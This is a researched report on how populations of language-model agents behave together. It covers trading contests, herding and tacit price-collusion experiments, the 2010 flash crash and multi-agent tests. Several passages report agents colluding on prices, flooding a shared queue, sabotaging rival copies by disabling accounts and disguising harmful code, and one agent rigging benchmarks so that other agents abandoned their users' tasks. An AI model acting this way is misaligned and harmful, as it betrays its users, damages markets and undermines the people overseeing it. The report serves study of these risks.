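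Eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in four competitions, with $10,000 each per competition. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that they lost about a third of the money overall and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. Many of them traded too often. In one competition, Qwen made 1,418 trades, while Grok 4.20, given the same prompt, made 158 and had the best result of the series.

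A smaller contest in July 2026, Agents of Wall Street, gave five agents about $1,000 each to trade for a week. Cryptoast's *Trading crypto* reports that only Grok made a profit, of $3.69, and that it never changed its portfolio. The article says the agents traded cryptocurrencies, but the organiser had announced that they would trade digital tokens that track stocks.

Short contests are weak evidence of which model trades best. The 32 results in Alpha Arena come from the same two weeks and the same group of stocks, so one market movement could have hurt many of them at once. But the blog Flat Circle, which Business Standard cites, followed 11 such arenas and found that the median model made money in only two. Most professional funds also do worse than the market, so a fair test would compare the models with an index over a much longer period.

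Contests are even weaker evidence about populations. A $10,000 account is far too small to move a large US company's share price, so the agents hardly affected one another through the market. Given identical instructions, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falls, and Qwen borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets. This suggests some variety in a market with many models, but it doesn't show how a thousand copies of Claude would behave.

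### How many agents trade?

Financial firms use language models widely for tasks related to trading. Business Standard describes models that read news for investment funds, draft memos and detect fraud. For trades with real money, firms still prefer a "human in the loop", a person who supervises or approves what the system does. Exceptions include Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund driven by language models.

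Private investors may be handing over control faster. According to harbourfrontquant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?*, brokerages such as Robinhood have introduced services that let customers trade through AI agents. People can also download open-source trading agents. HeadTopics reports that two such projects, TradingAgents and ai-hedge-fund, have 124,000 and 65,000 "stars" respectively on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are bookmarks, so they don't show how many people run the programs or trade real money with them.

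Some agents can move money without trading. HeadTopics mentions Freysa, an agent that someone tricked into paying out $47,000 in prize money, and AIXBT, whose control panel a hacker used to transfer about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. These cases show that people have given individual agents access to real funds, but not how common this is.

Research from financial authorities provides little data on how much trading LLM agents do, and neither of the following papers measures it. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tested the quality of stock recommendations, but not how many investors act on them. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, used laboratory experiments to study whether models follow the crowd when they invest.

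None of these accounts documents a live deployment with thousands of LLM trading agents. The contests had five to eight agents, and TwinMarket reached 1,000 only in simulation. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a simulation with thousands of agents, but those agents formed expectations about inflation and unemployment.

Thousands of AI agents could already be trading. If many customers of one brokerage each connected an agent, the brokerage would host a large agent population that nobody designed. An outsider would see only orders from many accounts. The brokerage might be able to tell which orders came from agents, but perhaps not which model each agent used. A useful survey would therefore count the agents that can place orders without approval, and record how much money they control and which models they share.

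### Older trading programs

Automated trading is much older than language models. For decades, programs have bought and sold by fixed rules or statistical formulas, often within a fraction of a second. They provide the best evidence of what happens when many firms' systems interact in a real market. A firm can test its own program in advance, but not against its rivals' secret programs. Losses can also mount before anyone steps in, as when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

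This history is relevant to LLM agents because they trade under the same market rules. Their orders can trigger other programs' orders, and exchanges can halt trading whether the orders come from a person, a formula or a language model.

But LLM agents make decisions differently from the older programs. An engineer can usually read a fixed rule such as "sell if the price falls by 2%" and tell when it will apply. An LLM agent may sell because of a news story, and a small change in its prompt may change its decision. It can also act on a false story that a program using only prices would never read. Language models are too slow for the fastest kinds of trading, so firms are more likely to use them to choose a strategy that a faster program carries out.

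Some trading programs also learn by trial and error without using language models. They resemble LLM agents in that nobody writes their final strategy by hand. But they learn from rewards in one market, while a language model brings habits from its training text, which includes what people have written about bubbles and crashes.

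## Could agents herd, collude or crash a market?

A thousand independent traders are usually steadier than one, because some buy too much while others sell too much, and their mistakes partly cancel out. LLM agents that share a model may not be independent, so they could all make the same mistake at once. They might also keep prices high without agreeing to, or react to one another's trades until a price collapses. The evidence on herding and collusion comes mostly from laboratory experiments on agents. The best evidence on crashes comes from a real market, but the programs trading there long predated LLM agents.

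### When numbers stop helping

Suppose n agents each place an order, and the size of each order varies with standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the correlation between any two orders, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total is nσ² from the individual orders plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average order:

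σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316σ | 0.330σ | 0.608σ |
| 100 | 0.100σ | 0.141σ | 0.554σ |
| 1,000 | 0.032σ | 0.105σ | 0.548σ |

The average of many agents' decisions becomes steadier as their number grows if the agents are independent. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the average can never fall below √0.3, or 0.548, times that of a single agent, and ten agents already bring it close to that limit. Errors cancel among a thousand such agents only about as well as among three independent ones. If each order typically varies by 100 shares, the combined order of 1,000 agents varies by about 3,200 shares when they are independent and by about 55,000 when the correlation is 0.3.

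Using several models can help more than adding agents. If the 1,000 agents were split evenly across five unrelated models, with a correlation of 0.3 between agents on the same model and zero between agents on different models, the figure would fall from 0.548σ to 0.246σ. Real models are unlikely to be completely unrelated, because they learn from much of the same text.

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Correlated orders are dangerous when the shared reaction is wrong or when too few traders are willing to take the other side. They aren't always harmful. If a company turns out to be insolvent, its shareholders have good reason to sell, and the price should fall.

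### A herding test for language models

In economics, herding means ignoring your own information to follow the crowd. To test whether language models herd, Hansen and Lee repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

In that experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and a program adjusts the price after each trade. The price starts at 50, rises to 70 after one purchase and reaches 84.48 after a second. Before each trade, the traders state what they would do for each signal. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is using their own information, while one who would buy on either signal after a run of purchases is herding.

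In the basic version, traders should always follow their own signal, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. The four models tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro) fully followed their signal in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The models planned to make the same trade whatever the signal in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals, and the models' trades in these cases always went against the crowd.

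Some of this independence arose because the agents often mistakenly ignored the trading history when valuing the asset. In one case, the price had fallen to 15.52 and an agent chose to buy even with a bad signal. It calculated that a 30% chance of being worth 100 made the asset worth 30. But the price was low because other traders had been selling, probably on bad signals.

In a second version, the pricing program has no information about whether news has affected the asset, so it adjusts the price in small steps and traders can profit by following the crowd. The models followed their own signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, although herding would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions.

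When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was optimal, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore reduce the reluctance to herd that makes the original result reassuring.

### No herd, same mistake

Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI could mean fewer bubbles, though they call this speculative. Another of their tests points to a different risk. They replaced white and blue with red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of the usual Western meaning, and explained this in the instructions. After the change, on average, a quarter of the models' decisions were errors, in which an agent sold on good news or bought on bad.

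These errors came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong. Llama 3 often responded optimistically to green signals despite being told what they meant. Nova Pro's decisions stayed mostly rational, and Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. A market with all four models would have had some disagreement, but if every agent had used Claude 3.5, they would all have been wrong together without copying one another.

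The herding test can't rule out this kind of failure, because it gives every trader a separately drawn signal, so agents that follow their own signals act differently from one another. In a real market, thousands of agents may read the same company announcement. Suppose 1,000 agents all act on one shared signal that is right 70% of the time. None of them is herding, but 30% of the time all 1,000 are wrong together. With 1,000 separate, equally accurate signals, the chance that most of them are wrong is practically zero.

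So the experiment is good evidence that these models rarely copy the crowd, at least unless they are told when doing so would benefit them. It provides little evidence about correlated behaviour from a shared model, which Hansen and Lee explicitly left to other research. Ross and colleagues' simulated market is closer to that case, and its LLM traders stopped improving prices once they all read the same false commentary. The good result for Claude 3.7 suggests that newer models will stop making particular mistakes, such as the colour confusion, but agents that share a model will still share whatever mistakes remain.

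### Why competitors might keep prices high

Tacit collusion means that competitors hold prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. It depends on meeting the same competitors again and again. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied it in a game with two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. The demand formula and settings in their study imply these approximate profits per period:

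| Prices | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A charges 1.66, B charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. If the firms are separate and compete only once, each gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches 1.47, where neither can do better by changing its own price. If they compete every period, a firm that undercuts gains 7 at first but loses 12 in every later period if its rival responds by dropping to 1.47 for good. The threat of a price war can therefore keep both prices high even if the firms never communicate.

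Earlier research had found this behaviour in Q-learning programs, which keep a score for each possible action and update it by trial and error. Economists doubted that firms would use them to set prices, because the programs need long training and competitors can exploit them. Language models don't need this training, so *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls LLM agents plausible candidates for setting real prices.

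### What the pricing agents did

Fish and colleagues gave each firm its own GPT‑4 agent and ran the game 42 times, for 300 periods each. After each period, the agents saw both prices and their own sales and profits. They also wrote plans and insights for their next prompt. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told them to collude, or that the competitor was also a program, and they could communicate only through their prices.

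Half the runs used a prompt that told agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other half used one that mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits were roughly 28% above the competitive level. With the profitability prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

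To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. They found only 239 in more than 88,000 sentences, but nearly all of them were about avoiding a price war. They then reset the game to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Planning to avoid a price war therefore does raise prices, but each change is only about 5% of the monopoly mark-up, so this is probably not the whole explanation. The researchers erased the agent's insights along with its plan, which may have affected the results.

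The agents retaliated only mildly. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, agents with the profitability prompt cut theirs by about 0.01 in the next period, and those with the undercutting prompt by about 0.002. Even if the rival kept its price low, the profitability-prompt agents' cut would grow to only about 0.02. At that rate, a firm that lowered its price from 1.92 to 1.66 would still earn about 39 per period, up from 34. These estimates come from the price changes that occurred in the runs, so the agents might have responded more forcefully to such a large cut. Still, expected retaliation seems to have discouraged price cuts in these runs more than actual retaliation did.

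### Do the results hold up?

Fish and colleagues changed the experiment in several ways, including varying demand at random and giving one firm a better product, and prices stayed above the competitive level each time. When they told the agents to prefer early profits to later ones, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as without the instruction, although in theory firms that care less about the future should compete harder today. Agents given this instruction also wrote about price wars more often. Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future made the agents think about it more.

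In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT‑5.2, using the profitability prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, so the effect was still present after two years of progress in language models.

When one firm used the profitability prompt and the other used the undercutting prompt, both still charged more than the competitive price. But the firm with the profitability prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself, and its rival earned more by undercutting it. A firm may therefore have a reason to choose a more competitive prompt if it expects its rivals to be cautious. The test varied the prompts but not the model, so it doesn't show what happens when different models compete, such as GPT and Claude.

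Agents can also avoid competition by choosing different products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) tested agents in a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. With several products available, the agents divided up the market. Companies run by people sometimes do the same. This can be harder to recognise as collusion because firms may specialise for ordinary reasons, such as lower costs.

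In all these experiments, the agents could not communicate directly. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate and did so to collude. Real agents might therefore collude more readily than those in the pricing game. Asking a model about its intentions doesn't help much in predicting collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no.

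Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing. They also cite research showing that mark-ups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing of any kind. The faster growth isn't evidence of collusion, because a firm can also raise its mark-up by predicting more accurately what customers will pay.

### Two sellers or a thousand

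Collusion between two agents doesn't necessarily extend to a large population. Consider a textbook market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. If n sellers share the monopoly profit equally, one of them can slightly undercut the rest and take the whole profit for one period, which is n times its usual share. Suppose the others then drop their prices to cost, so that nobody makes a profit again. If a seller values a profit in the next period at δ times the same profit now, it will keep to the high price only if

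δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

δ has to be at least 0.5 with two sellers and at least 0.999 with 1,000, so in the larger market even a slightly impatient seller would undercut. The calculation also assumes that everyone notices the price cut, which is less likely in a crowded market.

A shared model could weaken this protection. The formula assumes that each seller decides separately whether to undercut. If 1,000 shops used the same agent with the same cautious prompt, all of them might avoid undercutting by default, even without a threat. Fish and colleagues point out that sellers could realistically end up with identical instructions through platforms for sharing prompts. Their experiments had only two sellers, so this remains a hypothesis.

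### Traders that learned to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for the same problem in a simulated financial market whose traders used reinforcement learning, not language models. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated version of economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading game.

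In Kyle's game, some traders know what an asset is worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker sees only the total of their orders and uses it to set the price. Informed traders who buy a lot of an undervalued asset push up its price and reveal what they know. They could all earn more if each bought less, but each is tempted to buy a little extra before the price rises, much as a firm is tempted to undercut a rival's price.

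Dou and colleagues found that the programs learned to hold back "without agreement, communication, or intent" and earned more than they would have under competition. Prices became less informative as a result, which hurts people who use them to judge what an asset is worth.

Dou and colleagues identified two ways this happens. One is a price trigger, which works when there is little random trading and many investors largely ignore information about the asset. A program trades modestly while the price looks normal. An unusual price suggests that somebody has traded too aggressively, so the program trades aggressively in response. With more random trading, an unusual price could be chance, so the threat of retaliation is less of a deterrent.

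In other conditions, the cause is a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. A program tries an aggressive trade, loses money through bad luck, and gives the trade a low score. It rarely tries the trade again, so it never learns that the trade is usually profitable. If a trade does well by luck, however, the program repeats it until the score becomes more accurate. Several programs can become cautious this way without punishing one another.

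Brown (2025) argued in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues themselves rule out. His objection is fair for over-pruning, where each program has simply failed to learn. It is weaker for a price trigger, where the programs respond to aggressive trading in a way that discourages it. Other investors lose money whatever the behaviour is called, but the word matters in law, because an agreement is often what makes conduct illegal.

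The results don't transfer directly to LLM agents. A language model doesn't normally change its internal settings after a bad trade, so it can't over-prune in quite the same way. But an agent with a memory could write "aggressive trading loses money" after one unlucky day and follow that note for months. The price trigger seems more likely to transfer, since the pricing agents also showed concern about retaliation.

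### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Nearly five months later, staff at the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions themselves took no position on its findings.

Prices had been falling that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. According to passages quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), the fund manager Waddell & Reed then started a program to sell 75,000 E‑Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Each minute, the program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program finished within 20 minutes.

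High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They didn't want to keep them, and too few longer-term investors were buying, so the traders rapidly resold the contracts to one another. The official account calls this a "hot potato" effect. Every resale added to the trading volume, which caused the selling program to sell more.

A simplified example shows how strong this feedback could be. Suppose other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the minute. The program's sales then settle at

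900 / (1 − 0.09m)

contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands five times, the program sells about 1,640 a minute instead of 900. If it changes hands twelve times, sales never settle and keep growing until the program runs out of contracts.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, the futures fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling shares. This pushed a large fund that tracks the same index down by about 3%. The worst minute in the futures market began at 2:45, and prices started to recover after a brief trading halt. A second shortage of buyers then hit individual shares. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some 8,000 shares and funds lost as much as 15% before rebounding.

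### Who was to blame?

CME, the exchange where the futures traded, disputed the focus on one seller. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's trading in E‑Minis and less than 9% of trading while the program ran. It also called the sale a legitimate hedge and said the market's mood had been clear well before the orders arrived.

These percentages are consistent with the official account. When high-frequency traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises but nobody takes on the risk for long. The official account itself warned that high volume isn't a reliable sign that buyers are available. The net amount somebody had to absorb was what mattered, and this sale was the largest change in any trader's E‑Mini position so far that year.

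CME's argument is stronger against the claim that the program alone caused the crash. Markets absorb large sales on most days, and Euromoney found people in the industry who weren't convinced by the regulators' explanation. In 2015, US prosecutors charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with manipulating E‑Mini prices on the day of the crash by placing large orders he planned to cancel. There is good evidence for a feedback loop among automated traders, but it's less clear how much each participant contributed.

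### What a crash among LLM agents might look like

LLM agents are too slow for hot-potato trading, but they could start it by telling a faster program to sell. They might, however, avoid the selling program's mistake of following a fixed rule that ignores price and so keeps selling into a collapse. A language model might detect that the price has dropped 5% in a few minutes without any news, and pause. This would be sensible for one agent, but if thousands of agents that had been buying paused for the same reason, the market would lose its buyers while the price was falling and buyers were most needed.

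A crash driven by LLM agents might therefore take hours instead of minutes and begin with a news story. Some agents would sell on the story, others would read about the fall and sell too, and each round could make their orders more correlated. People would have more time to step in, but they would find it harder to tell a false alarm from justified selling, because each agent could give a plausible reason for its decision.

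This scenario is hypothetical, but in 2010 separate programs with reasonable aims did make each other's problems worse through feedback. Whether LLM agents would do the same depends on how alike their decisions are and how much money they control.

### What the authorities have observed

Official papers describe limited use of AI agents in finance so far. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation on AI in June 2026. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that financial firms already use agentic AI for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work. These agents can cause harm, but they don't move share prices by trading.

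That spring, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole UK financial system, similarly judged that firms hadn't yet deployed agentic AI in ways that would threaten it (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026; Bank of England, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

An article on interest.co.nz cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) analysis showing that some AI-based funds adjust their holdings much faster than traditional funds. The analysis concerns real investments, though "AI-based" covers many methods besides language models.

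### What they fear

The same article warns that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting at the same time to the same information. This is the IMF's forecast of how the correlation problem could play out. *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) adds that without early policy action, instability could become faster and more correlated. On collusion, Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets* reports an IMF warning that trading agents may unintentionally widen spreads (the gaps between buying and selling prices), which would raise investors' costs on every trade.

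The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee expects risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms increasingly intend to use advanced AI. It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). Researchers writing for the ECB, the euro area's central bank, have simulated another danger, in which AI investors withdraw large amounts of money because they doubt an investment or see others leaving.

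Many official warnings about AI concern risks other than trading by agents. In July 2026 the Bank of England called AI a growing threat to financial stability. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*, report that its reasons were investors' heavy bets on the technology's success and banks' greater vulnerability to cyberattacks. A market could crash because AI companies disappoint their shareholders, even if no agents are trading.

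The FSB has also focused on dependence on a small number of suppliers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes the FSB's advice to authorities on monitoring this. A regulator that counts only banks may see ten independent firms and miss that their agents all run on one company's model. Even a list of suppliers wouldn't show how similarly the agents behave. Adrian's proposal that central banks run system-wide exercises with AI scenarios could help. If the organisers gave every firm's agents the same news and compared the resulting orders, they could estimate ρ before a real crisis.

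## What collective behaviour appears in controlled experiments?

In controlled experiments, researchers can run the same agents repeatedly and change one thing at a time, which they cannot do with a real market crash. This makes it easier to tell whether a group pattern came from the agents' instructions, their training or their interactions. The experiments covered here study the agents themselves rather than using them to simulate people. Many used models that have since been replaced.

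### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play the naming game, a standard model of how people settle on shared words. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes the results of its last five games. The program shuffles the list of letters every time, so no letter benefits from coming first.

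The prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and didn't mention a group, so an agent had no reason to think that its partner kept changing. Even so, in groups running on each of the four models, every agent ended up choosing the same letter. Groups running on three of the models agreed within about 15 rounds, while those running on Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. In further tests with Llama 3, groups of 200 also agreed.

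The agents reached agreement by reacting to their latest result. In a version with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Once one letter becomes slightly more common by chance, agents that use it match more often and keep it, while agents that fail to match it tend to adopt it. Its lead grows until every agent uses it.

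The researchers told agents to score points by matching a partner, but did not tell them to create a group-wide convention. Agents that never met would have had no way to agree on an arbitrary letter, so the consensus came from interaction, like the blocks in Schelling's row.

Training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the result would look the same if the models were reproducing what they had read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally. Ashery and colleagues also found the same kind of agreement using random six-character strings instead of letters. Leakage could explain why agents copy a successful choice, but it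 hardly explains why a group settles on one random string rather than another.

### A bias that appears in groups

If agents had no preference among letters, groups would agree on each letter equally often. When Llama 3 agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and their groups then agreed on A. In that case, the group amplified a preference that each agent already had.

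When the only choices were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. But groups of these agents agreed on M in all 40 runs.

The bias came from how agents reacted to past games. When an agent had failed twice, first choosing M and meeting Q, then choosing Q and meeting M, it chose M next 85% of the time. If agents treated the letters equally, they would choose Q 85% of the time after the reverse history, first choosing Q and meeting M, then choosing M and meeting Q. They did so only 45% of the time. By the third game, the overall share of agents choosing M had risen to 56%, and their habit of repeating successful letters then increased it further.

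The claim that single agents lack the bias is therefore only partly true, because a lone agent would show it if given the right invented history. Training creates the bias, and interaction between agents produces the histories that reveal it and then magnifies it. A developer who tests only an agent's first choice would miss the bias.

### How many agents can overturn a convention?

Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that had already agreed on one letter and made some of the agents choose the other letter every time. If enough agents do this, the others fail to match so often that they switch too. In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority had to make up about 25% of the group to cause the switch.

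| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn an agreement varied by model. With Llama 3, one committed agent in 48 could overturn agreement on Q, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups needed a committed majority to give up M. Claude's bias towards M is uncertain, because a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

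The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between models. The researchers ran each test ten times, but only three times for Llama 3, whose agents also remembered three games instead of five. For the other models, they counted only takeovers that happened within 30 rounds.

All four models are now superseded, and tests on other models show that agents can agree quickly simply because they share a habit from the start. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups on six models agreed within 50 games. For the five models with full records, agents matched on the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 games. Their agreement was therefore correlated behaviour, not a convention formed through interaction. In the same study, six committed agents, a quarter of the population, replaced an established name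 after 162 games.

Someone could cause such a takeover deliberately, and *Indirect tipping* (2026) studies committed agents as a way to attack a population. Which agents interact with each other may also matter. Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random, while *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) studies the game on networks. It uses recorded response patterns from four models instead of querying a model for every move, which makes long runs practical.

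### Same model, same idea

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives several examples of agents making the same choice without any reward for matching. When 30 agents began building a game at the same moment, 18 of them named their working branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These matches probably don't depend on interaction, since the agents used the same model and much the same prompt.

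Agents that make similar choices can still fail as a group when they share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that tried the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The tactic may have come from training, but it took many agents to jam the queue, so the jam was emergent as well as unintended.

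Anthropic's agents also matched one another's prices in a market game, even without private messages. The company expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would, and says it is very uncertain how they will interact at scale.

### A forum for 45 agents

Anthropic's work on finding software vulnerabilities also shows how far agents can organise themselves. The company gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a shared forum and a virtual machine each. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

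Agents that shared a forum built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although nobody had assigned them specialities. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents with assigned search areas found 21 using 6.5 million. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods complemented each other. The experiment doesn't show that the forum caused the specialisation, because the independent agents also had less freedom to choose where to search.

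Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, since one agent's missed flaw doesn't damage another's work. Coordination was harder in Anthropic's game-building test, which used groups of 10 to 80 agents. Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them. Many changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files, so a high merge rate can mean that agents are working separately. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and merged most of their changes.

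### Whom to believe

Groups of agents can also reason worse than a single agent would with the same facts. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to everyone favoured the worse option, but each agent also held private facts that together favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

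People make the same mistake, because discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows. Trusting a lone dissenter more would help agents, but it could also make them easier to deceive. In another test, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. Training affects both results, since Mythos 5 did much better than other models on the same tasks.

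### Three agents, one program

In a test of conflicting goals, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies did not know about one another at first. With every model tested, they soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction and responded with sabotage. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as someone else's.

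The researchers created the conflict but didn't ask for sabotage. The escalation came from interaction, since a lone agent would have had no opponent. Training influenced how the conflicts ended. In 120 runs per model, 98% of the Mythos 5 conflicts ended in a truce, while most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or were never settled. The worst results therefore came from older models, although newer ones also began with sabotage. In some Mythos runs, one agent locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

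Several Mythos 5 groups agreed to hold a contest between the languages. In one group, the agent using Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up the task their users had set. A contest like this may settle the conflict peacefully, but it leaves two of the three users without what they asked for.

Anthropic says it's an open question how to give agents both the freedom to work unsupervised and the judgement to stop and ask a person. It sees no evidence that these failures are permanent or that they will go away on their own.

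### Is the group more than its members?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces a test to distinguish coordination from correlated behaviour. The test measures whether the agents' choices predict what happens next better together than separately.

Suppose agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, and their choices determine the group's next result. One bit is the amount of information needed to decide between two equally likely answers.

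| How the next result arises | Bits from A's choice | Bits from B's choice | Bits from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B choose independently, and the result copies A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B always choose alike, and the result copies them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B choose independently, and the result is 1 only if they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, anyone who sees only one choice can do no better than guess, while anyone who sees both knows the result. This is synergy. In the second row, each choice gives the same information, which is redundancy. Riedl's method divides the total information into these parts:

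I(A, B; next) = unique to A + unique to B + redundancy + synergy

Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared each result with shuffled versions of the same data.

He applied the test to a guessing game. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden number. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many agents there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

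Suppose two agents must make guesses that add up to a hidden number, 35. If both use the same halving strategy, they might each guess 25, then 12, then 18, for totals of 50, 24 and 36. They can never reach 35 this way, because two equal whole numbers add up to an even number. They have to make different guesses, such as 17 and 18 or 10 and 25, without discussing them.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT‑4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first, plain prompt gave the rules and recommended halving. The second added an invented character for each agent. The third also told agents to think about what others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

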